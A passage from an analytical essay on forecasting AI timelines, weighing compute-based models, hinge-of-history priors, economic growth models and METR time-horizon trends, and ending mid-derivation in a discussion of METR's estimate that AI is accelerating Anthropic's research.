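Moving from the first column to the second brings the medium-horizon date forward by about twelve years. Cotra would have had to divide the requirement by tens of thousands to get the same change. Mistakes about growth rates have a larger effect because they compound every year, while a mistake about the requirement shifts the date only once. Alexander reports that keeping only the anchors near the middle hardly changes the model's results, so the strange evolution anchor, which attracted much of the early criticism, mattered little.

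Cotra's prior for the computing power required spanned more than thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but she used a single value for each growth rate. Before most of the data came in, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised the model as overconfident, saying that quantities like algorithmic efficiency should have had distributions of their own. If Cotra had given a one-in-four chance to algorithms improving threefold a year, her probability of transformative AI by about 2032 would have risen from around 10% to around 20%.

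Cotra also limited how much better algorithms could reduce the requirement, to about a thousandfold on the medium-horizon anchor. Threefold annual progress would reach that limit by 2026. After that, only spending and cheaper hardware could help, which would delay the date to about 2043. Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones, but that is true only if the correction removes the limit as well as raising the rate.

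The wide prior still helped because it left an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030. Raising 8% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12, while raising 1% to 50% takes a ratio of 99. The prior's width could reduce the effect of a mistake about how much computation is enough, but it couldn't make up for treating the growth rates as known.

Users can also change the model's forecast considerably by adjusting its many inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each input to what he thought was more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. One critic asked why anyone should trust a model that can produce 2030 as easily as 2050, and suspected that people choose the date first and then the inputs. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, he had changed his intuitions after working with the model, not fitted the model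 to them. He agreed that people often do the latter, and said he openly did so himself. The inputs are at least specific enough to check. Later data supported Kokotajlo's assumption of faster growth over Cotra's, which comparing the two forecast dates could not have shown.

Growth rates may now be harder to forecast than in 2020, because AI has begun to affect them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects capabilities to improve faster as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little. If he is right, researchers would still need computing power for experiments, but the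 size of the largest training run would be a less reliable measure of AI progress.

Some forecasters still use effective computing power but no longer estimate the amount needed from the human brain. In the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland and colleagues estimate the amount needed for an Automated Coder from the length of programming tasks that AI can already complete.

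## Does a forecast need stronger evidence because it makes our time exceptional?

Forecasts based on computing power don't account for how strange it would be for superintelligence to arrive within the lifetime of people alive today. Some philosophers think this matters a great deal. Civilisation could last for millions of centuries, so the claim that this century decides its fate starts out very improbable.

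### One century in a million

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the hinge of history. William MacAskill, also a philosopher, questioned this in a 2019 essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He supposed that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, until the last stars form. That chance alone gives it an expected future of a million centuries:

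$$10^{10}\text{ centuries}\times 10^{-4}=10^{6}\text{ centuries}$$

If each century in a million-century future is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is ours is one in a million. If we consider only the first tenth of that future, the chance rises to 1 in 100,000. He later restated the prior as 1/*n* for a civilisation that lasts *n* centuries, which avoids guessing how long ours will last.

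By Bayes' rule, raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11,000. He puts the ratio from a clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance at around 3, and a ratio of 100 conventionally counts as decisive. The case that this century is exceptional rests on informal arguments about future technology, and he doubts these can be thousands of times stronger than a good trial.

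He also estimated the ratio more directly. People at the hinge of history would surely see signs of it, but so did many people at other times, such as the early Christians and those who lived through the Reformation or the world wars. (The Qin philosopher Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the neighbouring states because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages".) If people in only 1% of other centuries would see equally strong signs, the ratio is 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to just 1 in 1,000.

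MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, counts people instead of centuries. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. He adds that the claim that we are so influential is fishy as well as improbable. Every order of a deck of cards is equally unlikely, but someone who deals the cards in perfect sequence should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Someone who concludes that they live at the most important time should likewise suspect their own reasoning. People notice the events of their own time most, and those who want action on a danger have a motive to exaggerate it.

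MacAskill measures how "influential" a time is by how much good an extra unit of resources can be expected to do if someone spends it directly instead of investing it. His hypothesis also includes a vast future population. Superintelligence could therefore arrive in 2030 and the hypothesis could still be false, for example if nobody alive could foresee the effects of their choices, or if all civilisation ended soon afterwards.

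The tiny prior counts against an early date only if we also assume that the first superintelligence will settle how the whole future goes, a view MacAskill attributes to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Someone who rejects the hinge hypothesis, that people now alive are among the most influential ever, has to reject either the early date or this assumption, but can keep the other. Suppose Dora gives superintelligence this century a 10% chance and the hinge hypothesis a 0.1% chance. She is consistent as long as she thinks superintelligence this century would have at most a 1% chance of making the hinge hypothesis true.

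### Ord's alternative

Toby Ord replied that the 2019 essay's conclusion depended mostly on its choice of prior. He thought the prior should give later centuries a lower chance, because some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity dies out this century, or some group permanently fixes civilisation's values, nothing comparable can happen in the next.

Ord therefore started from Laplace's rule, which gives roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance for the next century because *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event. He prefers a version called the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to very high and very low rates and halves the figure to 1 in 4,000. He then measured time in human lives. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts as about a twentieth of human history. Measured this way, the chance is 5%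 with Laplace's rule, or 2.5% with the Jeffreys prior.

| Prior | Starting probability | Likelihood ratio to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances over a million centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 | 111,000 |
| Equal chances over 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 |
| Jeffreys prior, counting centuries | 1 in 4,000 | 444 |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 222 |
| Jeffreys prior, counting lives | 2.5% | 4.3 |
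| Laplace's rule, counting lives | 5% | 2.1 |

Someone who can't choose between these priors will end up closer to Ord. A 10% weight on the last row is enough to give a starting probability of 0.5%, which a ratio of 22 then raises to 10%.

MacAskill answered that Ord's figures are for a decisive event happening this century, whereas his own are for our having more influence than almost anyone else. Exactly one person will be the most influential, so in a population of *n* each person's chance should be 1/*n*. Laplace's rule instead gives three people in turn chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which add up to 3/4 rather than 1. It would also have made the first human 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow.

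Ord agreed that the rule doesn't suit superlatives of that kind when the size of the population is known, but pointed out that extinction or a permanent fixing of values this century would go a long way towards making this the most influential century. So a prior that nearly rules out ours being the most influential century also nearly rules out those events, before anyone has looked at the dangers. In the published chapter, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring. He accepts that earlier people may have more influence, but wants to treat the reasons for this as evidence, not as part of the prior. He also objects that Ord's method would have predicted that the most influential people had very probably lived already.

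One participant in their discussion pointed out that the first year in which anyone was called Steve is likely to come much earlier than the year with the most Steves. A prior that declines with time suits firsts, such as the arrival of superintelligence, while MacAskill's prior suits claims about rank. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that we are the most influential people ever, but a much weaker reason to doubt a forecast date for superintelligence. Ord's figures aren't a timeline either, because they cover decisive events of every kind and change a hundredfold with the choice of clock.

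In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023) argues that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous in important ways. He also criticises both of MacAskill's main arguments, the argument from the low prior and the argument that people's influence has grown with their knowledge, so later generations will probably have more influence than we do.

### Are all views of the future wild?

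For years, Holden Karnofsky doubted forecasts of transformative AI, mainly because they made the present so special. He came to think that other forecasts did too. *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* compares three views of whether people, or machines descended from them, will settle the galaxy.

He thinks AI could set off an explosion of productivity this century, and that expansion through the galaxy could follow quickly. The universe is nearly 14 billion years old, and filling the galaxy might take another billion or so. If he is right, we are living at the very start of the relatively short period in which an almost lifeless galaxy fills up.

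A more conservative person might expect the necessary technology to take 500 years, or even 100,000 years, with many civilisations rising and falling in the meantime. Even the longer delay would be less than a pixel wide on a chart of the galaxy's history, so people alive today would still be among the first of an enormous number of people.

A sceptic thinks the expansion will never happen. Space settlement may be impossible, nobody may want it, or humanity may die out first without leaving intelligent machines behind. Karnofsky gives such possibilities a total chance of more than 50%, but thinks it would take wild confidence to call them overwhelmingly likely. The galaxy looks empty and feasible to settle, and he finds it hard to see how it could be both unless our situation is very unusual. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his mind considerably, because they would suggest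 that whatever stopped other species from expanding will stop us too.

If rival hypotheses all make our position equally strange, the strangeness can't count against any one of them. This is a good reply to the conservative on a scale of billions of years. It is weaker against the sceptic, because being among the first hundred billion or so people is unremarkable if humanity dies out fairly soon. It also does little to support a forecast about this century. If the expansion begins at a random time in the next 100,000 years, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beginning in the next hundred. The age of the galaxy is no reason to prefer the 2030s to the 2530s, so someone who dates superintelligence to the 2030s needs other grounds for doing so.

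### How long can 2% growth last?

Karnofsky's case for this century in particular begins with economic growth. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, takes 2% a year as typical of the richest countries and asks what would happen if the world economy kept growing at that rate for 8,200 years:

$$1.02^{8200}\approx 3\times10^{70}$$

The galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's. He concludes that growth must eventually stagnate, collapse, or explode and then run into limits. An economy that doubled every year could keep doing so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for about 20.

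Some readers objected that people can create more value without using more material. Karnofsky replies in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* by imagining that every atom in the galaxy is a person, and that each second of each person's life is worth as much as the world now produces in a year. Growth of 2% a year would pass even that level after about 9,000 years. He concedes that this doesn't prove such growth impossible, and that growth might decline gradually from here.

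The calculation gives a latest date for the end of present growth, but almost no information about how soon it could end. A hundred years of 2% growth would make the economy only about seven times larger, which wouldn't strain any physical limit. If growth must end within 82 centuries and is equally likely to end in each, the chance that it ends in this one is about 1.2%. Even if it did, growth might slow down rather than speed up.

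Today's fast economic growth weakens the prior that treats a million centuries alike. Unless there are long periods of decline, the economy can grow this fast for only about 80 more centuries. MacAskill considers fast growth the best argument that our time is unusually influential. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of very fast growth, he reasons, there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. Spreading that 10% evenly over a hundred centuries gives ours 0.1%, which is a hundred times the 1 in 100,000 he started from. Separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 would then raise it to 9%. But he sees nothing in the growth argument that distinguishes this century from the next few dozen.

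### Hanson's growth modes

To estimate how soon growth might change, a forecaster can look at how often it has changed before. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output going back two million years. In Hanson's preferred model, the economy has had three modes, each with its own steady growth rate.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Doublings of output |
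|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

The 6.3 years is the doubling time the industrial mode should eventually reach. In 2000, output was doubling about every 15 years, and Hanson explains the difference by a slow transition from farming.

The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. If the next growth mode is faster by a similar factor, the economy will double every week or two. Hanson's best guess is that computers that replace most human labour could cause this.

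The model is much less informative about when the next mode will begin. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996, before the paper appeared. Another way of counting doublings gives 2067 or 2075. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, it gave nearly the same speed for the industrial mode but dated its arrival to 2060 instead of 2020. In a revision that December, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

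As with Ord's prior, the result depends heavily on how time is measured. Measured in years, two new modes in two million years is one per 10,000 centuries, so a new one this century looks very unlikely. Measured by growth, a new mode has arrived after roughly every eight doublings of output. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, and at that pace it would double about five times in a century. If each doubling has a one-in-eight chance of bringing a new mode, the probability of one within a century is about 49%. Measuring by growth seems more sensible, since inventions come from people and resources, but two events are too few to estimate a rate reliably.

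### What does Roodman's 2047 mean?

Growth may also have accelerated continuously, without separate modes. *A note on historical economic growth* treats both as possible explanations of why the economy has grown so much faster since the Industrial Revolution. In the simplest model of continuous acceleration, output *Y* grows according to

$$\frac{dY}{dt}=aY^{c},\qquad c>1$$

With *c* equal to 1, this would be ordinary exponential growth. With *c* above 1, a larger economy also has a higher growth rate. The solution is

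$$Y(t)=\left[a(c-1)(t^{*}-t)\right]^{-1/(c-1)}$$

which reaches infinity at the date *t*\*. Every time the remaining wait halves, the growth rate doubles.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 to fit a growth model with random shocks, which allow for events such as plagues and depressions. The fitted model makes an infinite economy practically certain, though Roodman had hoped the shocks would make it only possible. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

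The year 2047 is when output would become infinite if the fitted pattern continued, which can't happen. It isn't a forecast of superintelligence, because none of the data concerns AI. The 95% range covers random events and imprecision in fitting the curve, but not the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. Some evidence suggests the shape is wrong. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the paths the model generated from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower than the model would predict.

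An earlier curve of this kind has failed. *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), fitted one to world population and found that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The date was probably meant as a joke, but the curve had fitted two thousand years of data. As Roodman notes, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable. When his model included natural resources that growth uses up, output shot up and then crashed. He thinks another economic explosion is likely if the long-run pattern continues, most plausibly through AI, but he also considers a collapse possible.

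### Could AI restart the acceleration?

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) offers an explanation of why such curves stopped fitting the data. For most of history, more output meant more people, who had more ideas, which led to more output. From about 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, which ended this feedback loop. Growth in income per person in the leading economies then settled at about 2% a year.

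AI that could do people's jobs would restore the loop, because businesses could spend their extra output on building more AI workers. Davidson puts the probability that this leads to explosive growth (more than 30% a year) by 2100 above 10%. He bases this on a better than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a better than one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow.

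Davidson doesn't think growth of 30% a year can be ruled out just because it is far outside anything on record. World growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900, so ruling out faster growth for lack of precedent would have been wrong repeatedly. A stronger objection is that a few essential tasks might be hard to automate and limit growth in the rest of the economy. He also admits that many economists explain the Industrial Revolution as a single jump in growth, which gives less reason to expect another.

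Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examine the mechanism in more detail. In one of their models, output depends on technology *A* and capital *K*, which includes AI workers:

$$Y=AK^{\beta}$$

Growth accelerates if β, which measures how much output rises when factories and workers increase, plus a measure of the returns to research is greater than 1. A best estimate of those returns for the United States is 0.32, which already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. On that estimate, β must be above 0.68. If doubling every factory and worker doubles output, β is 1, so growth would accelerate.

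Hardware able to match a brain costs an estimated $15,000. If AI workers at that price were as productive as the average American, investing about 20% of output would be enough for the economy to grow 30% a year, even without improvements in technology.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls these forecasts a trivial consequence of "knife-edge" assumptions, meaning that a tiny change in one number turns slowing growth into explosive growth. This seems too harsh, since β can fall well below 1 before the acceleration disappears. Davidson makes the opposite complaint, that steady exponential growth usually requires a number to take one exact value. But the foundation is right that most of the result comes from assuming that AI can fully replace human labour, because the loop stays broken if it can't.

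Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn against much confidence in that figure. They cite possible regulation, shortages of land and energy, and the risk of applying economic models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. The models describe what AI workers would do to the economy, but not when advanced AI will arrive. They mainly help a forecaster who would otherwise dismiss an early date because the economy has never grown explosively.

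### Thorstad's case against rapid self-improvement

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that extraordinary claims about AI need extraordinary evidence. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he criticises the idea that AI will soon become far more intelligent than people by improving itself. That would require its intelligence to keep growing very fast, and he argues that such growth normally slows down.

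One reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A process with many parts can also go only as fast as its slowest part. Physical resources run out, too. Finally, Thorstad points out that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear improvements in performance, for example in chess ratings.

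How much that last point matters depends on the scale. Each extra 400 points on the chess rating scale multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a straight line in ratings is an exponential curve in odds. General intelligence has no agreed scale that would settle which description is more useful.

Diminishing returns are a more serious problem for rapid self-improvement, but they don't settle the matter either. Research slows if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the research workforce. AI could make that workforce grow extremely fast, possibly fast enough to compensate. Thorstad's argument also concerns how fast AI would improve once it can improve itself. Even without an explosion, AI could still surpass people gradually, and possibly soon.

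### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products built on them and from the adoption of those products, which depends on how quickly people and institutions can change. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganized their employees' work, which took decades.

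This is a strong argument against expecting the whole economy to change within a year or two of a technical breakthrough. It is a weaker argument against superintelligence itself arriving early, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that research also depends on the outside world, since developers need real-world use to learn what works.

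They later explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project in late 2025, they agreed that AI with the full abilities of a human expert would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. The two groups still disagree about whether that is likely.

### Whose view is the default?

Each side would like its opponents to carry the burden of proof, and each can point to a record that seems to justify this.

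| Whose view | What they expect by default | Why |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | Our century is not the decisive one | It is one of a vast number |
| Karnofsky | Present growth gives way to something very different | It is recent, unusually fast and can't last |
| Hanson | A much faster mode of growth eventually arrives | Farming and industry each brought one |
| Most economists, as Davidson describes them | Income per person keeps growing by about 2% a year | It has done so in leading economies for over a century |
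| Thorstad | Self-improvement slows down | Research usually meets diminishing returns |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI changes society over decades | Earlier general-purpose technologies did |

Davidson suggests giving more weight to the recent record when forecasting the near future, because its data are better, and more weight to the long record when forecasting distant dates. Someone who trusts neither explanation should adopt what he calls the ignorance story, which is that growth has risen greatly before for reasons nobody fully understands, so it might again.

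That advice is sensible for growth, but it doesn't justify a particular probability of superintelligence by 2030. A forecaster can reasonably start from the recent record, which makes a sudden change in the economy within four years look very unlikely. But if they have already lowered their prior because the change would be unprecedented, they shouldn't also demand a higher standard of evidence for the same reason.

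## How far can a trend be extended beyond the data?

A forecaster who starts from the recent record has to choose a curve to fit to it. A straight line, an exponential and an S-curve can all fit the same few points closely but give dates decades or centuries apart. Extending any of them also assumes that whatever has driven the trend so far, such as bigger budgets or a supply of untried ideas, will continue to drive it in the same way.

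### Why early data don't reveal a ceiling

Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-curve. In its simplest form, a quantity *y* approaches a ceiling *L* according to

$$y(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

where *k* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the time at which *y* reaches half of *L*. Long before *t*₀, this is almost identical to the exponential

$$E(t)=L\,e^{k(t-t_0)}$$

and dividing one by the other gives

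$$\frac{y(t)}{E(t)}=1-\frac{y(t)}{L}$$

The S-curve is only 1% below the matching exponential at a hundredth of its ceiling, and only 10% below at a tenth. But from a tenth of its ceiling, the S-curve can double only about 3.3 more times, while the exponential can keep doubling indefinitely.

Most measurements of AI are too imprecise to show a 10% gap between an S-curve and the matching exponential. When METR (2026) revised its best-known test in January, the top of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. With a range that wide, an S-curve would pass its halfway point before the exponential fell outside the range. Testing a long series of models helps, because doublings take longer as the quantity nears its ceiling. But the doubling time is only 11% longer than at the start when the quantity reaches a tenth of the ceiling, and it isn't twice as long until the quantity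 is halfway there.

A trend that has held so far shows only that its ceiling isn't very close. To estimate where the ceiling is, a forecaster needs separate evidence about what could stop the trend.

### Hanson's straight line

Starting in 2012, Robin Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, and hardly any had seen progress speed up. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

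It is sensible to ask researchers about progress they have seen rather than have them predict the future. But the estimate of centuries depends on assuming that progress continues at a constant rate. If a subfield had covered 5% of the distance to human level and its total progress doubled every five years, it would need only 4.3 more doublings, or about 22 years. Nobody had measured that distance either, so there was no way to check whether each percentage point took the same amount of work. Hanson also began asking in the year deep learning took off, so the twenty years the first researchers described came before the methods that now dominate the field.

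### Measuring progress in hours

METR's time horizon gives the distance a unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. People with relevant expertise first do the tasks, so that the researchers know how long each one takes. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If *h* is the human time for a task, the chance of success is

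$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log_2 h)}}$$

where *a* and *b* are the two numbers that METR fits for each model. The 50% horizon is the value of *h* at which this equals one half, so its logarithm is *a*/*b*. The logarithm of the 80% horizon is (*a* − 1.39)/*b*.

Both horizons come from the same two numbers, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at the hardest tasks, because that flattens the whole curve. The horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, though people often mistake it for the time an AI can work alone. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish in minutes a task that would take a person 12 hours.

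| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Understanding AI collected these values, which amount to about ten and a half doublings. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the doubling time over the longer period since 2019 at seven months, possibly falling to four in 2024. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now manage tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time is about 3.6 months.

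The table rules out a straight-line trend, because the horizon grew by minutes in 2023 and by hours in 2025. Hanson's percentages could not be checked this way. At a constant rate of 12 hours every seven years, the horizon would take more than a thousand years to reach a working year.

The newest points are the least certain. As of January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on its choice of tasks.

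### From three hours to a working year

Suppose an AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time, and someone wants to know when it will do the same with tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{2000}{3}\right)\approx 9.4$$

The doublings take about three years at four months each, and about five and a half years at seven months each. The starting point has little effect compared with changes in the doubling time. In early 2026, METR's chart put Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, and starting from there removes less than half a doubling.

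| Doubling time | If the first doubling takes 4 months | If the first doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 3.1 years | 5.5 years |
| Falls by 10% with each doubling | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |
| Rises by 10% with each doubling | 4.8 years | 8.4 years |

An AI that reached this level would do long, well-defined software tasks fairly reliably, but it might be poor at deciding which tasks are worth doing, so it would not necessarily be superintelligent.

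The calculation extends the trend by nearly as many doublings as there have been since GPT-3.5. Gott's formula gives a rough idea of how risky that is. It gives a trend that has lasted seven years a 31% chance of ending within the next 3.1 years and a 44% chance of ending within the next 5.5. Knowledge about budgets, chips or data should override these figures.

A trend can also jump. In 2020 AI Impacts published a search for single events that brought as much progress as many years at the earlier rate. It found ten clear cases of more than a century's progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Another 53 events caused smaller or less certain jumps. The researchers looked especially for trends where someone suspected a jump, so their count can't be used to estimate how often jumps happen in technology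 generally.

AI Impacts looked for jumps worth at least ten years of progress, which are easier to find in slow trends. Progress in explosives had been so gradual that one invention could be worth thousands of years of it. With a doubling time of four months, a ten-year jump would multiply the time horizon by a billion. The time horizon is 9.4 doublings short of a working year, which is only about three years of progress at that rate, so even a single new model that achieved all of them overnight would not count as a jump. The rarity of historical jumps is therefore little reassurance about AI.

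### Doublings that get shorter

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the first takes *d*, then the total time for every doubling that will ever happen is

$$d+0.9d+0.9^2d+\dots=\frac{d}{1-0.9}=10d$$

If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. An infinite horizon is less absurd than an infinite economy, because it would mean only that the length of a task no longer affects whether the AI succeeds.

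There is a reasonable argument for expecting each doubling of AI's time horizon to take less time than the last. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, explains that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should need few new skills to work for several months. Similarly, a person who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year one. So if AI is to match people at long projects, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. But the argument doesn't show when that point comes, or whether each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last or 2%.

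The timelines model published with *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to this 10% rule. In 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique, which Zvi Mowshowitz praises and discusses at length in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. Titotal objected that the model's curve, which reaches infinity on a fixed date, came with little justification and fitted METR's earlier data poorly when extended backwards.

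In the worked example, starting from 10 seconds instead of three hours would delay a working-year horizon by more than three years if the doubling time stayed at four months, but by only ten months if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. A model that assumes shrinking doubling times gives an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is today, because the date depends mostly on that assumption.

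Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and promised changes to the write-up, but disagreed with titotal about method. The dispute was partly about the purpose of such a model. One reader thought the model mainly formalized its makers' beliefs, which can be useful, but would not persuade anyone who had already rejected the arguments for those beliefs.

The doubling time has fallen since then. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including the time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of models that reason at length before answering. That supports a steeper trend, but it doesn't show that the doubling time will keep falling, because a single new method could have raised the growth rate just once.

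### Do longer horizons mean more useful work?

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike most work. In its November update, METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is difficult when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is correct. Choosing a research direction is one task with this problem, and it matters a great deal for how soon AI could replace researchers.

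A trial from early 2025 shows how far benchmark results can be from performance in practice. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the trial, in which METR had 16 experienced software developers do 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI use randomly allowed or disallowed. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The models in the trial are long out of date, but the developers' mistake about their own productivity is still relevant because much of the later evidence is self-reported.

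Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses more recent data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff gave to AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

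Part of the 33-fold gap comes from METR timing its tasks with people who have general skill, when an expert on a particular project might be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap. But if real-world horizons also double every four months, a horizon estimate that is 33 times too high makes a forecast only about 20 months too early.

Naam's more serious claim is that the gap between benchmark and real-world horizons is widening. OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If this continues, the 9.4 doublings could take far longer in practice than on METR's tasks. It is hard to be sure, because staff choose which tasks to give the models. If they give better models messier work, the success rate on tasks of a given length will rise more slowly than the models improve.

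### A model of the feedback loop

The AI Futures Project has since built the AI Futures Model, which simulates research at an AI company, to try to represent why progress might speed up. AI that writes code lets researchers run experiments sooner, and AI with better "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth running, gets more out of each one. The experiments lead to better algorithms, and so to AI that is better at coding and at choosing experiments. Limited computing power for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slow this loop. Each forecaster chooses a range of values for the inputs, and the model draws from those ranges repeatedly to produce a distribution of dates.

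The inputs still require a lot of judgement, since nobody has good data on quantities like research taste. But people can check at least one of the model's predictions before superintelligence arrives, namely how much AI already speeds up AI research. In August 2026, even Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, the boldest in the group, produced less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

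### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November METR published an estimate of about that size. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR says Anthropic gave it access that included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and METR accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models.

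The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Todd's best guess is that this version contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch's. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is now about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other causes played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025. If the total speed-up is 1.9 times and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would give a speed-up of about 1.7 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

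That is a bigger claim about researchers than it seems. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from doubled progress to the help researchers must be getting. (Ajeya Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the study.) Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better algorithms, and only the algorithms have sped up. If algorithms used to supply a share *s* of the growth, then doubling the total means that they must improve faster by a factor of

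$$\frac{1+s}{s}$$

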